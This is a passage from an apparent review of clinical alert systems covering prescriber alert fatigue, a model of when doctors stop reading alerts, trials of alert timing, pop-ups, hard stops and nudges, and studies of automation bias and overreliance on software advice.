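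### What hospital logs cannot settle

All these studies of real alerts were observational, and none randomly varied the number or quality of alerts. The doctors who see the most alerts also differ from the rest in other ways. In Cho and colleagues' study of kidney alerts, for example, prescribers with more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the others. The alerts may have worn down the first group, but these prescribers may also have been treating patients with long-standing kidney problems whose prescriptions already allowed for them.

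Following the same doctors over time removes some of these differences, but other things change in the meantime. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, the Seoul team's earlier study, covered 18 months and found that the override rate rose most among doctors who received the most alerts. But the hospital's log counted re-entered orders as accepted alerts. If some doctors later learned to click through alerts instead of re-entering their orders, the override rate would have risen even if they read the alerts just as carefully as before.

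Few researchers have tried to follow responses over the long run. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) included 67 papers on hospital systems. Almost half of the evaluations took place within six months of launch, and none of the studies was designed to measure how the same system's reception changed over time. The reviewers excluded another 196 papers because they didn't report how long the system had been running.

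A trial could separate the explanations better by randomly assigning some doctors to receive fewer alerts of the same quality, and others to receive the same number of alerts with a larger share of them useful. If only the first change helped, overload would be the more likely cause, and if only the second helped, distrust would be.

### A simple model of when to stop reading

The model below uses invented values to illustrate how prescribers could learn to distrust alerts. Nobody has fitted it to real prescribers.

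Let *p* be the chance that the next alert is useful, *V* the value of a useful alert to the prescriber, and *c* the cost of reading one. Reading pays if

*p* × *V* > *c*

This resembles the action threshold, but applies to the decision to read an alert rather than the decision to treat. If reading an alert takes five seconds and a useful alert is worth four minutes of the doctor's time, reading is worthwhile only when more than one alert in 48 (about 2.1%) is useful.

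The doctor doesn't know *p* and has to learn it. Suppose that a new doctor has no idea how good the alerts are and considers every value of *p* from 0 to 100% equally likely. After reading *n* alerts, of which *k* were useful, the doctor's best estimate of *p* is

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Before the first alert, the estimate is 50%. After ten useless alerts in a row it is 1 in 12, or 8%, and after 50 it is 1 in 52, or about 2%. This doctor would stop reading after the 47th useless alert. Clinicians in the New York study typically got about 1,000 drug alerts a year, so they would reach that point in less than three weeks.

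Some doctors would stop reading alerts when they should continue. If 3% of the alerts are useful, reading them is worthwhile on these assumptions, but about one doctor in four would see no useful alert among the first 47 and give up. These doctors would have no way to discover their error, because they would no longer see whether the alerts were useful. If the hospital then rewrote its rules so that one alert in five was useful, doctors who still read the alerts would soon notice, but those who had stopped would still estimate that only 2% were useful.

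Real people don't usually stop so abruptly. In the first factory experiment, nearly half of the students with unreliable alarms still responded to some of them, which looked irrational given the odds. In a clinic, that inconsistency could be useful, because a doctor who still reads one alert in ten would find about two useful ones in every hundred after the improvement and might start paying attention again.

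Much depends on *V*. A useful alert that prevents a serious injury is worth far more than four minutes of anyone's time. If *V* were ten hours, reading alerts would be worthwhile even if only one in 7,200 were useful, so a doctor should keep reading through thousands of useless ones. But the doctor spends the five seconds now and seldom learns that an alert prevented an injury, and could therefore easily set *V* too low.

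Opioid overdose scores make learning even harder. If an alert correctly flags a patient who overdoses nine months later, the prescriber may never hear about the overdose, and the alert looks the same as a false alarm when it appears. Experience can teach prescribers whether alerts offer anything new or usable, but little about how accurate the score is. They could come to believe that the alerts are almost never right, even if the score performs as its developers intended.

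### Where attention fails

Logs record only the final click. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals to find out what happens before that click. The doctors said their attention failed at several stages.

Prescribers sometimes didn't notice alerts, mainly passive ones, although one doctor said that alerts in general had become "part of the furniture" and that their eyes would glide over a notice that a patient's medicines were about to expire. More often, prescribers recognised an alert from its title, colour or layout and closed it without reading the rest, which one described as "it's an ECG one, cancel".

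At the next stage, doctors relied on their earlier judgement of an alert instead of assessing it again. One doctor recalled reading an alert properly the first time and deciding it wasn't relevant. From then on, the doctor knew it only as the irrelevant one and didn't remember which drugs it had named. Finally, clicking past alerts became automatic. Some doctors broke the pattern after a mistake or a change of role, but one of them said the complacency came back once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

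These accounts fit the habit and learned distrust explanations well, and one doctor mentioned the boy who cried wolf. They also partly support the overload explanation. The doctors complained about the number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several came at once, and some noticed fatigue mainly on busy shifts. Pagers, phone calls and messages competed with the alerts for their attention.

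Many of the doctors considered closing an alert at a glance efficient rather than tiring, and used the word "fatigue" only for alerts that took real effort to interpret. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they are tired of alerts could therefore miss those who read them least. Interviews have a similar limitation, because doctors can't describe alerts they never noticed.

Doctors can also learn from colleagues to stop reading alerts. New doctors asked colleagues how to respond and watched them click through alerts with obvious annoyance. In the reading model, these new doctors may start with an estimate well below 50% and stop reading after far fewer than 47 useless alerts.

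General practitioners describe much the same problem. Litchfield (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies of their experience, five of them from Britain. One doctor described getting six or seven reminders in a consultation, working through three or four, and leaving the one about blood thinners because it would take another five or ten minutes. The doctor had seen and understood the reminder but had run out of time, which is close to the fixed limit that could explain the New York figures.

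The review also gives a more positive reason why prescribers stop reading alerts. One general practitioner had seen many warnings so often that they knew them before they appeared, and called this educational. In the logs, a doctor who has learned what an alert teaches will look just like one who has learned to ignore it. Only their prescriptions would differ, because the doctor who has learned the lesson should set off fewer of these alerts.

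### Whether distrust spreads

Some doctors seem to judge all alerts by the worst ones, so a hospital's useless allergy warnings could make them distrust its overdose alert as well. Most of the Australian doctors described fatigue with particular types of alert, but one had become "suspicious of alerts in general", and another said they mistrusted the whole system after too many irrelevant messages. In two of the studies that Litchfield reviewed, general practitioners who had seen earlier reminders fail remained cynical about them. Missed warnings also caused distrust among Australian general practitioners in one study, who had noticed that their software didn't flag some interactions listed in printed textbooks.

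Doctors' behavior suggests that the spread of distrust from one kind of alert to another is far from complete. The Boston intensive care doctors, for example, overrode most kinds of alert but followed nearly all of one group of alerts about older patients. In the New York data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, by a factor of 1.9 for each extra drug alert, although they overrode almost every drug alert they saw. If distrust spread easily, they should have accepted fewer reminders.

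That result is uncertain because it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Ancker and colleagues suspect that it reflects patients who take many medicines. These patients set off more drug alerts and may differ in other ways that affect whether clinicians accept a reminder. Still, the result gives no sign that useless drug alerts made clinicians less likely to accept reminders.

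The factory experiments showed that people can distrust one signal from a system and still trust another. Students who had learned to ignore the system's false alarms kept trusting its green light, which was correct at least 86% of the time.

Distrust probably spreads most easily between alerts that look alike. One of the Australian doctors said that allergy and interaction alerts often looked the same and took longer to tell apart. Some doctors in Gainesville also had trouble telling the old and new naloxone alerts apart.

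The reading model shows why this could matter. Suppose one in five alerts of a new type is useful, but these alerts look the same as an old type that is never useful and appears nine times as often. Then only 2% of the alerts that look this way are useful, just below the 2.1% at which the doctor in the model stops reading. A doctor who could tell the two types apart at a glance would skip the old alerts and read the new ones.

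## How timing and form affect the response

Even a prescriber who reads and believes an alert may be unable to act on it when it appears. The doctor treating the knee patient could get the same warning about oxycodone at any of four points. The doctor knows more at each later point but also has more work to undo.

### From before the visit to the signature

When an alert appears before the visit, the doctor has time to study the record and hasn't yet promised the patient anything. But the doctor doesn't know how much pain the patient is in, usually can't change her treatment without talking to her, and may have forgotten the alert by the time she arrives.

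When a doctor opens the chart, they are about to see the patient, so this is a good time to remind them of something to raise, such as an overdue blood test. It is a poor time to warn about oxycodone, because the doctor may not be planning to prescribe it.

When a doctor selects a painkiller, the software can check that choice, and switching to another takes a few clicks. However, the software doesn't yet have the dose or the number of tablets, so it can't distinguish a three-day supply from a three-month one.

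When the doctor signs the order, the software can give its most specific advice because it has the whole order. By then the doctor has probably agreed on a plan with the patient, so choosing another drug means reopening that conversation and entering a new order. Adding something, such as naloxone, is still easy, which is a good reason for the Florida overdose alert to appear at this point.

An alert that recommends a different drug should come early, and one that recommends an addition can come late. This advice is based mostly on reasoning about how doctors work. None of the trials below varied only the timing of an alert.

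### An alert that came too early

One alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease appeared as soon as a primary care doctor opened the patient's chart. Before doing anything else, the doctor had to accept it, postpone it until the next visit or give a reason for overriding it. Its designers chose this moment because it was the only one common to every doctor's routine when the doctor could still prescribe.

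In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed the 1,243 times the alert appeared during a year-long randomised trial in 15 clinics. Doctors put it off 14.6% of the time and overrode it 59.6% of the time, for these reasons:

| Reason for overriding | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
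| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Other | 81 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |

The top three reasons account for 88% of the overrides. All three describe steps doctors normally take between opening the chart and prescribing, so many of these doctors may have had no objection to the advice. But the menu had only five options, and some doctors probably picked one just to close the window.

Doctors' typed comments are harder to dismiss. One wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early", and another demanded, in capitals, that the hospital remove an alert that stopped them from starting a visit. Others gave facts that the alert had missed, such as a past dangerous reaction to the recommended drug, normal readings at home, or a specialist already managing the problem.

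Doctors who accepted the alert often didn't sign the orders it recommended. Clicking "accept" only queued the orders for the doctor to sign. For the two main types of drug, doctors signed 33% to 39% of the queued orders to start treatment, but only 12% to 14% of those to change a dose. Samal and colleagues think the doctors agreed at first and then changed their minds. But accepting also let doctors close the alert without giving a reason, so some may have clicked it just to get to the patient.

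The alert improved care, even though it looked like a failure when judged by these clicks. Doctors ordered a recommended treatment for 49.9% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.6% under usual care, and blood pressure improved significantly more in the alert group. Many doctors apparently closed the alert, saw the patient and then prescribed the treatment in the ordinary way. A better-timed alert might have had the same effect with less annoyance, but the trial didn't test one.

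### Pop-ups and passive flags

Interruptive alerts can be annoying, so a hospital might prefer to show the same information on the screen without interrupting. Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested this with a suicide risk score in its neurology clinics, which didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*.

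When a patient checked in, the software estimated their risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. It flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits with a predicted risk of at least 2% and randomly assigned each to one of two alerts. In one group, a window popped up with a suggestion to assess the patient. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel of patient information, and the same window opened only if the clinician moved the cursor over them.

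| | Interruptive | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess the patient | 121 of 289 (42%) | 12 of 307 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 of 289 (22%) | 11 of 307 (4%) |

The first row exaggerates the difference between the two forms because it doesn't count clinicians who noticed the passive flag and asked the patient about suicide without opening the window. The notes are a fairer test, and there the interruptive alert still did about six times as well as the passive flag. Only about half of the clinicians who clicked that they would assess the patient recorded doing so in the notes.

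The passive flag does not seem to have helped. In the same clinics a year earlier, when there was no alert, clinicians recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients at similar risk. With the flag, the rate was, oddly, only half that. One possible reason is that the same clinicians saw both forms of the alert, and some may have come to assume that a visit without a pop-up needed no assessment.

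The interruptive alert had the unusual advantage of being rare. The 71 clinicians each saw about four pop-ups on average in six months, far too few to cause alert fatigue. A hospital that turned all its passive alerts into pop-ups shouldn't expect clinicians to act on 42% of them.

The pop-up was good at getting clinicians to respond, but the trial doesn't show that the interruptions were worthwhile. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. The researchers found no recorded attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group. Vanderbilt's records may have missed some events but are unlikely to have missed all of them, so the score probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin.

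### Alerts during visits and messages between them

Instead of interrupting visits with alerts, a hospital can also send doctors messages to read at another time. The BETTER CARE-HF trial compared the two approaches in more than 60 cardiology practices in New York. It focused on MRAs, a class of drugs that prolong life in people with a common form of heart failure. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the patients who could benefit from MRAs don't get them.

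*Building Electronic Tools To Enhance and Reinforce CArdiovascular REcommendations for Heart Failure* (Mukhopadhyay, 2025) describes two tools, an alert and a message. The alert appeared at the top of the chart during a visit, with the relevant test results and a pre-selected order for the drug. The message listed several eligible patients at once and stayed in the cardiologist's inbox until deleted. Both tools excluded patients for whom the drug would be unsafe, such as those with high potassium.

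Each cardiologist's patients were all in the same group. Cardiologists newly prescribed an MRA to 29.6% of the 755 patients in the alert group, 15.6% of the 812 in the message group and 11.7% of the 644 who had usual care. Compared with usual care, the alert led to one extra MRA prescription for every 5.6 patients and the message to one for every 25.6. Neither significantly affected prescriptions for other heart failure drugs.

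Cardiologists who tested early versions of the tools described problems with the messages. One ignored them because the list of patients was so long. Another wanted the date of each patient's next appointment and would not look it up. A third said a message every two weeks would be frequent enough to start ignoring. The researchers revised the tools in response, but a doctor reading a message still had to remember the advice or find the patient.

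The busiest third of cardiologists benefited most from the alert:

| Patients newly prescribed an MRA | Alert | Message | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest third of cardiologists | 31.2% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Other cardiologists | 28.2% | 19.6% | 14.8% |

The busiest cardiologists seem to have neglected the drug without the alert and caught up with their colleagues when they had it, which suggests that work overload does not make doctors ignore all alerts. An alert that gathers the test results and prepares the order saves a busy doctor some work, whereas most drug warnings add to it. The comparison by workload was one of several subgroup comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated the difference.

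The size of the overall benefit may not be typical either. A heart failure alert at Yale raised the share of outpatients who had a recommended type of drug added within 30 days from 18.7% to 25.7%, according to *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*. Mukhopadhyay's team is now testing the New York alert in other health systems.

Messages and reminders outside the moment of prescribing have had mixed results. In the American military's health system, a randomised trial of e-mail alerts about patients taking opioids together with benzodiazepines detected no effect on prescribing, according to Columbia Public Health. *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults* (2026), a trial with 201 primary care doctors, tested two sets of electronic prompts to stop or taper drugs that are risky for older patients.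 The prompts raised the share of patients whose doctors did so by 10.4 and 6.5 percentage points, RheumNow (2026) reported.

### Why pop-ups have low acceptance rates

The Vanderbilt and New York trials seem to contradict the best-known review of alert design, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019). In that review, prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice delivered in pop-ups that interrupted them, but 61.57% of the advice delivered in other ways.

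The contradiction disappears because the review provides almost no evidence about passive alerts on the prescriber's screen. Its comparison rests on 22 studies, 15 of them about pop-ups. In four of the other seven, the software alerted a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber. In two, the prescriber got a fax or a letter, and in one, the prescriber asked the software for a check. The review suggests that doctors accept more advice from a pharmacist than from a pop-up, which is plausible because the pharmacist can discard irrelevant alerts first. But the pharmacists mostly dealt with matters such as antibiotics and kidney doses, so their advice may also have been more useful to begin with.

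Hussain and colleagues also looked at three common variations on pop-up alerts: marking them by level of risk, adding buttons for likely corrections, and requiring prescribers to give a reason for an override. None clearly raised acceptance. But there were few studies of each, and they came from different hospitals with different alerts, so a moderate benefit could easily have been missed.

Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers measure them. Some count clicks in the alert window, while others search the patient's record for any later change that fits the advice. Three studies in the review did both:

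| | Counting clicks | Counting later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

Counting clicks misses the doctor who closes the alert and lowers the dose a minute later. Counting later changes includes those the doctor would have made anyway. In the usual-care group of the kidney disease trial, the software recorded alerts without showing them, and 34.6% of patients still got a recommended order. Counting later changes would treat those orders as responses to the alerts, so a comparison group is needed to measure what an alert changed.

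### Hard stops

A *hard stop* blocks an order outright. The doctor can't get past it with a click and usually has to phone a pharmacist. (Some researchers also use the term for alerts that merely demand an answer, as the kidney disease alert did.)

The best-known trial, the warfarin trial that ended early, began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. The hospitals wanted to stop doctors from combining warfarin with Septra, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose, because the combination makes bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered both, but some doctors went ahead anyway.

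The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to the hard stop or to the existing phone calls. According to the alert, the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case the doctor had to contact the pharmacy. Clinicians could get past the alert within the software only by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did seven times.

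The hard stop often kept clinicians from ordering the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the other group, which the software recorded but did not show. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

But the hard stop disrupted the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no infections or blood clots caused by the delays.

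Before the trial, the university's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding the alert from half the clinicians was ethical. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers checked for harm every month. After six of the planned seven months, the board decided that the four cases were serious enough to stop the trial.

We don't know whether the hard stop did more good than harm, because the trial counted reordered drugs and not bleeds. Given the numbers, though, the board's decision seems reasonable. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients. If one in 20 patients who take both drugs has a serious bleed, and the hard stop kept half of the 52 from taking them together, it would have prevented about one bleed, while four patients got their treatment late or not at all. A bleed may well be worse than a few days' delay, but this balance is far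 from the clear benefit the board had expected.

The design made such delays likely. The software blocked whichever of the two drugs the doctor ordered second, which was not always the one the patient could do without. When a pharmacist phones the doctor, the two can agree on a substitute. After a hard stop, the doctor has to make that call, and a busy trainee may put it off.

Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. A 39-fold overdose of an antibiotic would be another good candidate, because no patient could need it. Overdose risk scores are very poor candidates. For each patient flagged by Epic's score who would go on to have an overdose or a diagnosis, a hard stop on opioids would also block about 13 who would not.

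### Defaults, required reasons and lockouts

Most hospitals use milder ways to influence the response, but each has a cost.

A *default* is the choice that takes effect unless the doctor changes it. Defaults save work, and they were the most common technique in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of ways to steer hospital staff without interrupting them. Of the 24 interventions reviewed, 19 improved care, but only one of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias.

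However, a default also takes effect when the doctor isn't paying attention. The kidney disease alert preselected a blood pressure drug, and in four cases the doctor seems to have ordered one by mistake. One patient found losartan on her visit summary and wrote to say she had never taken it. The doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding and removed it. Defaults are therefore safest for actions that do little harm if the patient doesn't need them. An unnecessary naloxone spray mostly wastes money, whereas a blood pressure drug can make an older patient faint.

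A *required justification* makes the doctor give a reason for overriding the alert. Having to defend the decision in writing is meant to make doctors think twice, and earlier studies cited in the mPROVEN protocol found that such prompts reduced unnecessary antibiotic use and opioid prescribing. But a justification takes time to write and may not be true. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which doctors overrode interaction alerts by promising to monitor the patient. Researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of these cases.

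Doctors may also look for an option that doesn't require a reason. In the kidney disease trial, they chose one such option, "remind me next visit", 182 times, and in 18 of these cases they put the alert off again at the next visit. They may have been short of time at both visits, or they may have been avoiding having to give a reason.

A *lockout period* is the time an alert stays silent after a doctor responds to it. It spares doctors the repetition that leads them to stop reading alerts. But if the doctor clicked through the first alert carelessly, the lockout also removes a second chance to read it, and the patient's condition may change while the alert is silent.

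The right length depends on how fast the risk changes and on what the doctor did. In the Florida overdose alert, it ranges from a week to a year.

### Separating the flag from the prompts in Pittsburgh

Researchers in Pittsburgh are testing several of these techniques together with an opioid overdose score. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* randomly assigns 181 primary care practices to one of three groups. Doctors in the first group see nothing new. Those in the second see a passive flag for patients at elevated risk, in the same part of the screen that Vanderbilt used. Those in the third see both the flag and interruptive prompts.

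One prompt selects naloxone by default. It appears when the doctor enters any prescription, even for something unrelated to pain, if the patient has had no naloxone order in the past year. Three others ask for a written justification when the doctor

- starts an opioid for a patient who has had none for a year,
- orders a daily dose equivalent to more than 50 mg of morphine, or
- prescribes an opioid together with a benzodiazepine.

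A doctor can close any of these prompts without answering, but it will return at the next visit where it applies. Giving a justification silences it for three months. The score predicts an overdose over the same period, so a doctor may get only one warning about that danger. A doctor who justifies a dose slightly above the limit could apparently double it a month later without another prompt.

Comparing the second group with the first will show whether telling doctors about the risk helps by itself, and comparing the third with the second will show what the prompts add. The Vanderbilt trial had no simultaneous group without an alert, and BETTER CARE-HF had no passive flag, so neither trial could measure both effects.

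The Pittsburgh trial may be too small to show whether adding prompts to the flag gets naloxone to more patients than the flag alone. Its main analysis covers 798 patients, or about 266 per group. The researchers assumed that 12% of patients would have naloxone under usual care, 17.3% with the flag, and 20.7% with the flag and prompts. If those figures are right, a rough calculation suggests that the trial has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference between the last two groups. But the researchers assumed that the passive flag would produce more than half of the total gain, which looks optimistic given the Vanderbilt results. If the flag does nothing and the prompts still bring the figure to 20.7%, the chance of detecting the difference rises to almost four in five.

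The main outcome is a score from 0 to 3 after four months, with one point each for having naloxone, not taking a high dose of opioids, and not taking opioids and benzodiazepines together. The researchers expect at least 90% of patients under usual care to earn each of the last two points, so the result will depend mostly on naloxone. A patient with no opioid prescription automatically gets the opioid dose and combination points, so a doctor who abruptly cut off a patient's long-standing treatment would improve the score, even though this is one of the harms the models' developers most want to avoid.

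The researchers planned to measure the outcome after six months, but shortened the period because the health system was changing its records software. They will also count overdoses, although they don't expect enough of them to show a difference. They plan to analyze low-risk patients whose doctors had seen the alerts for other patients, in case the alerts changed how those doctors prescribe in general.

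The researchers do not appear to have published any results yet. Even if the prompts clearly succeed, the trial can't show whether a naloxone default for everyone who takes opioids would work just as well, because every prompt is for a patient whom the risk score has flagged.

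## How alerts lead prescribers to trust too much

Prescribers who override nine in ten alerts can still trust the software too much. *Overreliance* means following a wrong alert or taking the absence of an alert as proof of safety. The knee patient's doctor could cancel the oxycodone because of the mistaken codeine allergy, or could sign for a dangerous dose because no alert appeared. The hospital's log would show the cancelled order, but it has no entry when no alert appears, so studies of overrides can't detect the second kind of overreliance.

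### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define *compliance* as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and *reliance* as the tendency to hold off as long as no alert appears, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Meyer had proposed the distinction in 2001 in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, and psychologists have treated the two as separate behaviours since then. In his experiment, students did a sorting task in a simulated factory with the help of a warning signal. They adjusted partly to how good the signal was, but they were still responding to worthless warnings at the end.

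A false alarm gives people a reason to doubt the next alert, but not to doubt the software when it shows no alert. A miss happens when there is no alert, so it mainly reduces people's trust that patients without alerts are safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients taking opioids, six of the 100 patients with an alert overdosed, as did four of the 900 without one, so 99.6% of patients without an alert did not overdose. If the software showed alerts for another 100 patients who would not overdose, precision would fall from 6% to 3%, but 99.5% of the patients without an alert would still not overdose. A sensible doctor would take the alerts less seriously and trust the absence of an alert about as much as before.

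It is also very easy for prescribers to trust a tool when it gives no alert for a rare harm. Epic's opioid score missed most of the patients who had an event, but events were so uncommon that doctors would rarely see a miss that made them doubt the score.

People don't keep the two kinds of trust as separate as this reasoning suggests. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 undergraduates steady a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. Eight students had no alarm and eight had a perfect one. Another eight had an alarm that caught all 40 faults but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The last eight had an alarm that never went off falsely but caught only 8 of the 40 faults. The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

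Students whose alarm missed faults trusted it less when it was silent, but not when it sounded. They reacted to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). But they steadied the target less well because they kept checking the gauge themselves.

False alarms weakened students' trust in both the alarm and its silence. Students who had many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to react to a true one. They also steadied the target poorly while the alarm was silent, apparently because they were checking the gauge, even though this alarm always sounded when there was a problem.

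Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The constant noise may have disrupted the students' other task. A false alarm is also more obvious and annoying than a miss, so the students may have concluded that the whole system was bad. Or they may have read the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. The groups were too small to measure any of this precisely. The spillover also doesn't always happen, since the factory students in Manzey's experiments learned to ignore false alarms but kept trusting the green light.

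In the joystick experiment, the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show students whether they were right. Prescribers get no such feedback, so they could keep trusting the absence of an alert for much longer than the software's accuracy justifies.

### Medical students with correct, wrong and missing alerts

Researchers often call overreliance on software *automation bias*. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct test of it in prescribing. The 120 participants, all in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities, used a simulated system to prescribe for nine fictional patients. For each patient, they were given a short history and a list of three or eight medicines. One medicine on every list was a clear mistake that could harm the patient, in one case fatally, and the rest were safe.

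For three of the patients, the software correctly warned about the mistake. For another three, the researchers switched the alerts off and told the students they had done so. For the last three, the software missed the mistake and warned about a safe medicine instead. The researchers told the students beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always check each alert against a built-in drug reference.

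| Decision support | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Silent about the danger, with a false alert | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the students' mistakes. But when the software gave no alert about a dangerous medicine, the students did much worse than when they had no software and knew they had to look for themselves. They also followed almost two-thirds of the false alerts.

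The software was wrong for half of the patients it covered. Across all those patients, students missed 44% of the dangerous medicines with the software, slightly fewer than the 49% they missed without support. But they also left out 36% of the safe medicines, compared with 7% without support.

At these rates, students would miss 8.3% of the mistakes the software catches and 77.8% of those it doesn't. Software that catches more than about 41% of mistakes would therefore bring the total below the 49.1% that students miss without support. This assumes that students would trust the software equally however accurate it was, which is doubtful. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people notice fewer failures when automation is very accurate.

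Students with alerts seem to have made more mistakes partly because they checked less. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed how the same students used the drug reference. When students opened it, they spent 34% of their time in it without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. Those who didn't look up the relevant medicine made more mistakes. The researchers think that less checking very probably caused the mistakes, but students who check more may also know more about medicines.

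Checking a drug reference often did not stop students from following a false alert. Of those who opened the reference for the medicine named in the alert, 46% left that medicine out, even though the reference contradicted the alert. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Making a drug reference easier to open might therefore prevent fewer mistakes than a hospital hopes.

Interruptions and longer medicine lists did not clearly affect overreliance, which surprised the researchers. They suspect the longer lists were not much harder, because students without alerts missed about as many mistakes on them as on the short lists.

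Only seven of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair or worse. On their own they missed half of the dangerous medicines, so deferring to software they had heard was highly accurate may have seemed sensible. Experienced doctors know more, but they also work under time pressure. The students had no such pressure, and their decisions did not affect real patients. The results are therefore a better guide to doctors in their first weeks of work than to those who have already learned to dismiss alerts.

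The design also can't fully separate the effects of silence from those of the false alert, because both always occurred with the same patient. A student who had just dealt with an alert about one medicine may have assumed the software had checked the whole list.

### Physicians and a mistaken AI label

Medical training doesn't seem to prevent overreliance when the task is unfamiliar. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians, who averaged more than ten years' experience. The physicians saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

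The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Drug works equally well for all* | | | |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Rating of the drug (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
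| *Drug does nothing* | | | |
| Share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Rating of the drug (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug much more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive", and after seeing all 60 outcomes they still thought it worked better for those patients. As a result, many patients in the first experiment did not get a useful treatment. In the second experiment, physicians also came to believe that a useless drug worked.

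The physicians' own choices may have made the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because physicians gave the drug to more of the first group. A physician would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups to notice that the label made no difference. But this can't explain the second experiment, in which the two groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did.

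Some physicians may also have misunderstood what they were rating. In both experiments 70% of treated patients recovered, and the average ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70. Perhaps these physicians reported how many treated patients got better, without allowing for those who would have recovered anyway. That could explain much of their belief that the useless drug worked, but not the drug's lower ratings in the other group.

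The experiments don't show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI, since there was no comparison group with labels from another source or without labels. In two earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public showed much the same pattern with no mention of AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow it significantly more.

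The physicians also had reason to give the labels some weight, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels might have been a sensible response to uncertainty, but they argue that the final ratings should have reflected the outcomes the physicians had seen.

### Why doctors may ignore alerts and follow AI advice

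Doctors override most alerts about real patients, yet these physicians followed AI advice that the outcomes contradicted. The situation may explain this difference more than the AI does.

A doctor who gets an alert about oxycodone usually knows the drug and has met the patient, while the physicians in the experiments had only the label and the outcomes to judge by. A prescribing alert also generally conflicts with a decision the doctor has just made, and following it means more work. The label appeared before the physicians had decided anything and took no extra work to follow. Nor had the physicians spent years dismissing irrelevant labels, as prescribers have with alerts.

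An experiment on choosing antidepressants suggests that knowledge of the field offers some protection against wrong advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy from 0.357 to 0.299, a far smaller effect than wrong alerts had on the Australian students. Correct advice didn't significantly improve on the clinicians' unaided choices.

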